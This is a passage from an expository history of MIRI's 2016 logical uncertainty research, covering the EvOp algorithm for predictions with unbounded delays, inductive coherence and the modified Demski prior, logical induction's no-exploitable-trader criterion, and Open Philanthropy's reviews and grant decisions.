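In April 2016, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor moved the problem into online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of predictions and learns from the outcomes, in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. In MIRI's announcement of the result, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares called the Benford work a limited early version of it. The Benford algorithm looks for a single fixed frequency, while the new algorithm can also follow probabilities that change from one prediction to the next.

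In ordinary online learning, the learner sees each outcome before making the next prediction. A program that predicts the results of large computations from those of small ones waits longer and longer for outcomes, and by the time one computation finishes, the program has already made predictions about many bigger ones. Some computations never finish. The program should still do well on the predictable ones, such as whether the digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7, even if unpredictable ones come in between.

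Garrabrant and colleagues assumed that the outcomes are random, so that each has a true probability given what the program has observed, to avoid the question of what the "correct" probability of a fixed mathematical fact is. The program can consult a possibly infinite list of forecasters, each of which may decline to predict some outcomes.

The usual measure of success is regret, which is a forecaster's total loss minus that of the best forecaster on the list in hindsight. If the loss is squared error, a forecaster that gives heads a probability of p has a loss of (1 − p)² when the coin lands heads and p² when it lands tails. In many settings, a good algorithm's regret per prediction approaches zero. Garrabrant and colleagues found an example in which this is impossible.

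Someone flips a series of fair coins. Forecasters must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and they learn nothing about a coin until they have made all their predictions about it. The best prediction is always 50%. After six coins and 111,111 predictions, these are the total losses of a forecaster who always says 50%, a gambler who is always certain of heads, and a gambler who is always certain of tails:

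| Forecaster | Sixth coin lands heads | Sixth coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 27,778 | 27,778 |
| Always heads | at most 11,111 | at least 100,000 |
| Always tails | at least 100,000 | at most 11,111 |

The latest coin accounts for nine tenths of all predictions so far, so one gambler is always well ahead. After every coin, the 50% forecaster's regret is at least 15% of the number of predictions so far. Other forecasters have the same problem, because on a coin they know nothing about, they lose at least a quarter of a point per prediction on average, while the lucky gambler loses nothing.

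In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked experts to review this and other MIRI work. In its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer doubted the argument about regret, believing that the 50% forecaster's expected regret does vanish. Whether it vanishes depends on when one picks the rival. Anyone who picks a gambler before the flips should expect it to lose about 55,556 points, twice as much as the 50% forecaster. Garrabrant and colleagues define regret by picking the best rival after the flips and then taking the average, and on that definition their claim is correct.

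A standard algorithm that another reviewer suggested also fails on this example. It averages the forecasters' predictions, giving exponentially less weight to forecasters with higher losses. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that this algorithm is almost certain of heads after a long run of heads, and of tails after a long run of tails. Giving later predictions less weight can fix this, but the problem returns if the runs grow faster. Choosing the weights to suit each environment would be much like telling the algorithm the answer in advance.

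### Comparing forecasters on a few predictions

Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions far enough apart that the outcome of each is known before the next is counted. In the coin example, it therefore counts each coin at most once, so a long run of predictions about one coin no longer helps either gambler. Over a hundred coins, the 50% forecaster loses 25 points and each gambler loses about 50.

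The algorithm compares every pair of forecasters as follows:

1. It finds a prediction on which the two differ by more than a chosen amount, and waits for the outcome.
2. It adds the difference between their losses to a running score, with a small allowance in favour of the forecaster under examination.
3. It looks for the next disagreement and repeats the process.

EvOp grades each forecaster by its worst score against any rival, with a handicap for forecasters further down the list, and copies the prediction of the one with the best grade. Because of the handicap, a rival that waits longer has to show a larger advantage, so luck is unlikely ever to discredit a good forecaster.

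The main theorem applies to any part of the sequence where some forecaster on the list is optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible predictions from the observations so far and that the outcomes it predicts all arrive eventually. On that part, the difference between EvOp's loss and the optimal forecaster's loss approaches zero. The proof shows that the optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded, while the worst score of any forecaster whose predictions keep differing from the optimal ones by a fixed amount grows without limit. EvOp therefore eventually copies only forecasters whose predictions approach the optimal ones.

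Learning this frequency may take an extremely long time. Garrabrant and colleagues remarked that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". In the coin example, twenty comparisons require more than 10^19 predictions. The general bound applies only to a finite list of forecasters, and it depends on how long outcomes take to arrive and how often forecasters disagree. The waiting times compound with each comparison. If some computations never finish, there is no bound.

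### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem does not directly apply to the digits of pi, which are not random. It holds for fixed sequences that no program can distinguish from random ones, but a program can do no better than guess on these. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a similar result for sequences that merely look random to fast programs. They expected EvOp to work on such sequences too, but knew of no satisfactory definition of them in this setting.

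An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy objected to the assumption that an optimal forecaster is on the list. The reviewer thought this amounted to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well, which is much of what a theory of logical uncertainty has to explain. EvOp is also not guaranteed to match the best forecaster on the list if that forecaster is good but not optimal. Soares agreed that the assumptions were very strong, but said the aim was to face all computations at once and learn to predict the predictable ones. He thought the result was less trivial than the reviewers suggested, because it holds even in the coin example.

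One outside reviewer also found gaps in the proofs but expected that the authors could fix them. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, supplied the missing steps.

Soares did not consider the algorithm especially interesting in itself, but he was interested in how hard it was to combine with a separate method for respecting logical relations. Garrabrant and colleagues solved that problem with logical induction that September.

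## Can a reasoner respect logical relations before proving them, and learn frequencies too?

The Benford algorithm and EvOp learn how often statements of one kind are true, but neither checks whether its probabilities for related statements are consistent. In April 2016 MIRI illustrated this problem with two claims about a program, that it outputs an odd number and that it outputs an even number. The claims cannot both be true, so a good reasoner should give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, even if it lacks the time to run the program.

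Any coherent prior obeys this rule, but a method that only approaches a coherent prior in the limit could give both claims 100% until it has run the program. In *Uniform Coherence* (2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues note that requiring certainty about every theorem with a short enough proof doesn't help, because the method could still give a claim any probability until it found the proof.

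### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement. They consider an algorithm that works in rounds and gives every sentence S a probability Pₙ(S) in round n. They also consider series of sentences that a fast program can list, meaning that the time it needs to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The algorithm is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

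1. Its probability for a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If a fast program lists the series S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and each sentence provably implies the next, then Pₙ(Sₙ) settles on some value.
3. If fast programs list three series A, B and C, and for every n one can prove that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) + Pₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1.

The most important condition is the one on three alternatives. Suppose a program outputs an odd number, an even number, or nothing for each input n. For large n, running it may take far more time than the algorithm has in round n. The sum of the algorithm's probabilities for the three outcomes must still approach 1, so the sum for "odd" and "even" cannot keep exceeding 1 by a fixed amount.

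The same condition also applies to theorems. Let Aₙ be a theorem, and let Bₙ and Cₙ both be a contradiction. Exactly one of the three is true, and the probability of a contradiction approaches 0, so Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1. This holds even if the proofs grow so quickly that there is never enough time in round n to find the nth one. By a similar argument, if Aₙ and Bₙ are provably equivalent, the difference between their probabilities approaches 0.

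The condition on implications helps show that in an endless series of claims, at most one of which can be true, the probabilities must approach 0. For example, let Rₙ be the claim that the smallest counterexample to some conjecture is 3↑ⁿ3, and let Dₙ be the claim that at least one of R₁ to Rₙ is true. Dₙ implies Dₙ₊₁, so its probability approaches some value p, and the probability of "not Dₙ" approaches 1 − p. Exactly one of Dₙ₋₁, Rₙ and "not Dₙ" is true. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, the probability of Rₙ must approach 0.

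A series may also repeat a single sentence forever, so the probability of every sentence converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probabilities are coherent.

Inductive coherence is still a long-run property, so it doesn't limit how long the probabilities for any one program can take to make sense. But it does rule out an algorithm that, over an infinite series of programs, corrects its probabilities for each one only after running it.

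Garrabrant published the definition on a research forum in August 2015, in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, and asked whether any algorithm could satisfy it. He first called the property uniform coherence. "Uniform" refers to the single round after which all later theorems in a quickly listed series get a high probability, even those not yet proved. MIRI renamed the property inductive coherence in 2016, and the preprint uses both names.

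### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The answer to Garrabrant's question was yes. Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had modified Demski's prior so that it draws programs that list sentences, instead of drawing the sentences one at a time.

The procedure picks a program by flipping a coin for each bit, so it picks any given k-bit program with probability 2^−k. It reads the program's output as a possibly infinite list of sentences and accepts or rejects the whole list at once. Otherwise it works like the original, starting from a set of axioms.

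*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the key advance as giving some infinite lists of sentences a probability above zero. Soares's main example is the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which include infinitely many axioms of induction. A single short program can print all the induction axioms, but in Soares's account, Demski's original prior treats them as independent, so the probability that all of them are true is zero.

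*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* explains why the original prior cannot reliably do the same by drawing the sentence "everything program T prints is true". Suppose T prints only theorems. The original procedure may already have drawn "T prints at least one false sentence", and it must then reject the sentence that everything T prints is true. The earlier sentence is consistent with each theorem on T's list, just as a consistent theory can imply, for each particular number, that it has some property, while also implying that something lacks it. The modified version rejects T's list only if earlier sentences contradict theorems on it, which no consistent set of sentences does.

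As before, a computer can only approximate the procedure. In round n, the computer draws 2^n programs and runs each for 2^n steps. It goes through their lists in order and accepts each list unless it finds a proof of a contradiction that is at most 2^n symbols long. Pₙ(S) is the chance that the computer accepts S in round n.

The computer also rejects a set of sentences if, for some other sentence S, it would have to reject both the set with S added and the set with "not S" added. This ensures that it can always add S or its negation to an accepted set without having to reject the result.

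### Why the approximation is inductively coherent

Garrabrant credited the proof mainly to Fallenstein. It begins with a series of theorems. Suppose a 20-bit program lists them. Each draw has about a one in a million chance of picking this program. The chance that at least one draw picks it is 63% in round 20, which has about a million draws, and over 99.9% in round 23, which has about eight million.

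The computer could still reject the program's list if it had accepted contradictory sentences earlier in the round. But the program's first appearance has a fixed place in the order of draws, so only finitely many lists come before it. As n grows, the computer has time to find every contradiction among them, so the probability of the nth theorem approaches 1.

The next step shows that round n almost always accepts exactly one of Sₙ and "not Sₙ", for any series that a fast program can list. A program that prints only Sₙ needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 × log2(n) bits to specify n. If the fixed part is 20 bits, each draw has about a 1 in (2^20 × n²) chance of picking this program. Round 40 makes about a trillion draws, so it picks the program more than 600 times on average. The same reasoning applies to a program that prints only "not Sₙ". The extra test then guarantees that the round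 accepts one of the two.

Now suppose that, for each n, it is provable that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true. A fast program can list these theorems, so round n almost always accepts the nth one. It also accepts Aₙ or its negation, and likewise for Bₙ and Cₙ. Accepting two of the three, or none, would produce a contradiction that the computer finds in a few steps. Round n therefore almost always accepts exactly one, so the sum of their three probabilities approaches 1.

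If each sentence in a series implies the next, then in any complete theory the sentences are either all false or false up to some point and true afterwards. For each of these patterns, there is a program that lists the true sentences and the negations of the false ones. By the argument for theorems, the computer eventually accepts the program that fits the theory the random draws are building, so Pₙ(Sₙ) approaches the chance that the sentences become true at some point. The condition on contradictions also follows, because the negation of a contradiction is a theorem.

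### Does the modified prior predict data badly?

Demski later argued that the modified prior would do badly at ordinary prediction, because a program can choose which questions to answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time and has come up heads 30 times in 100 flips. A program that calls heads at random 30% of the time had a chance of about 3 in 10^27 of getting all these flips right. A program that calls only flip 101 could not have been wrong about the first 100. Having to specify the number 101 lowers its chance of being drawn by a factor of only about 10,000. Programs that skipped the first 100 flips therefore have almost all the weight in predicting flip 101, and their guesses need not be near 30%.

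Demski withdrew this argument in *Modified Demski Prior Problem*. It works if one adds each result to the axioms, because a program then survives as long as it doesn't contradict them, but it fails if one updates by Bayes' theorem. In that case, skipping the first 100 flips gives a program no lasting advantage, because programs drawn later still have to get those flips right.

In *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, Demski showed that the prior gives any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. If the fraction is one in a thousand, about ten extra bits of evidence are always enough to make up the difference. The prior also gives positive probability to some possibilities that Solomonoff's method excludes, such as the observations spelling out a complete theory of arithmetic.

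The original worry may still apply to mathematics. The digits of pi follow from the axioms, so the procedure treats a digit it has calculated like an axiom and rejects any program that guessed it wrong, which again gives silent programs an advantage. Demski conjectured, informally and without proof, that natural approximations of the prior would fail to learn such sequences for this reason, and that treating proved theorems as evidence, with Bayes' theorem, would solve the problem.

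### Two methods that did not fit together

Inductive coherence does not require a reasoner to learn frequencies. The probabilities of the ten possible values of a distant digit of pi must approach a sum of 1, but they could still be as uneven as Gaifman's 2004 proposal allowed. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged this in the preprint and said it was not yet clear how to reconcile their framework with the work on the Benford test.

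MIRI therefore presented the results of April 2016 as solutions to two separate problems. The modified prior's approximations respected logical relations before they were proved, and EvOp learned frequencies under strong assumptions. MIRI said that the method for one problem didn't seem to help with the other, and that the two looked "quite difficult to reconcile".

The modified prior rejects a program's whole list if it contains one contradiction, while EvOp keeps forecasters that are often wrong and compares their records. But EvOp judges each forecaster only by its losses, so it does not ensure that its predictions for "odd" and "even" are consistent with each other.

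### Prices that no trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction* (September 2016), Garrabrant and colleagues derived both properties from a single criterion. As in the Dutch book argument, a sentence's probability is the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The criterion is roughly that no fast program can compute a trading strategy that earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

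Suppose a reasoner prices "odd" and "even" at 60 cents each for one program after another. For each program, a trader can sell both shares for $1.20 and owe at most a dollar, gaining at least 20 cents. The trader only needs to know that the two claims can't both be true. Over an endless series of programs the profit would be unlimited, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually stop making this mistake.

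The same criterion covers frequencies. If the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stays at 15 cents, a trader can sell a share for each digit and gain an average of five cents per share, because only about a tenth of the shares pay out. If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader can gain just as much by buying. As long as no fast program can predict the digits better than their frequency does, the price must approach 10 cents.

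This criterion is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books, because a bookmaker who has calculated one digit can still win a bet on that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, though they call it impractical.

### What outside reviewers thought

Before MIRI released logical induction, Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results to help decide on a grant. Eight outside computer scientists and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Christiano, took part. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the three finished papers. Two of these, on inductive coherence and on learning with unbounded delays, concern logical uncertainty. The third, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about how a theorem prover can reason about its own proofs. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, also reviewed an early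 presentation of logical induction, but MIRI had asked to keep that result confidential.

The theorem-prover paper made the best technical impression. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. By contrast, one outside reviewer of the paper on delays thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct proof.

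Both outside reviewers of the inductive coherence paper were unimpressed, though one called it clearly written and thought its theorems seemed correct. This reviewer asked why anyone should care about series in which each sentence implies the next. The result about rival claims partly answers this, since its proof uses that condition. The reviewer's other objections are harder to answer, namely that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential and that there is probably no general way to tell how close its current estimate is to the final value. The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones do not, and Soares agreed that the paper lacked them.

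Open Philanthropy's internal reviewer doubted that inductive coherence had much to do with safety. A system that misses some patterns can be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Inductive coherence allows a system to be certain of something false when it has to act, as long as it would correct the mistake later. The reviewer expected to learn more from studying real systems such as AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion Go player that year. An outside reviewer of the paper on delays thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the problem arises from a lack of it.

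Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy described its view of the research's relevance as tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It recommended a grant of $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it recommended a further $3.75 million over three years.

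Before the reviews, Soares gave a 20% chance that outside reviewers would consider the inductive coherence paper good, and an 8% chance for the paper on delays. The response was lukewarm, as he predicted, but his forecast does not show that the work was better than the reviewers thought, because MIRI had expected them to be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

Soares did not find the inductive coherence paper compelling on its own either, and valued it mainly because it conflicted with the work on delays. Its algorithm's running time did not trouble him, because earlier ideal methods such as Solomonoff's could not run on any computer.

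Soares didn't expect advanced AI systems to be based on logic either. He regarded logical sentences as the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful than Open Philanthropy's advisers that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first.
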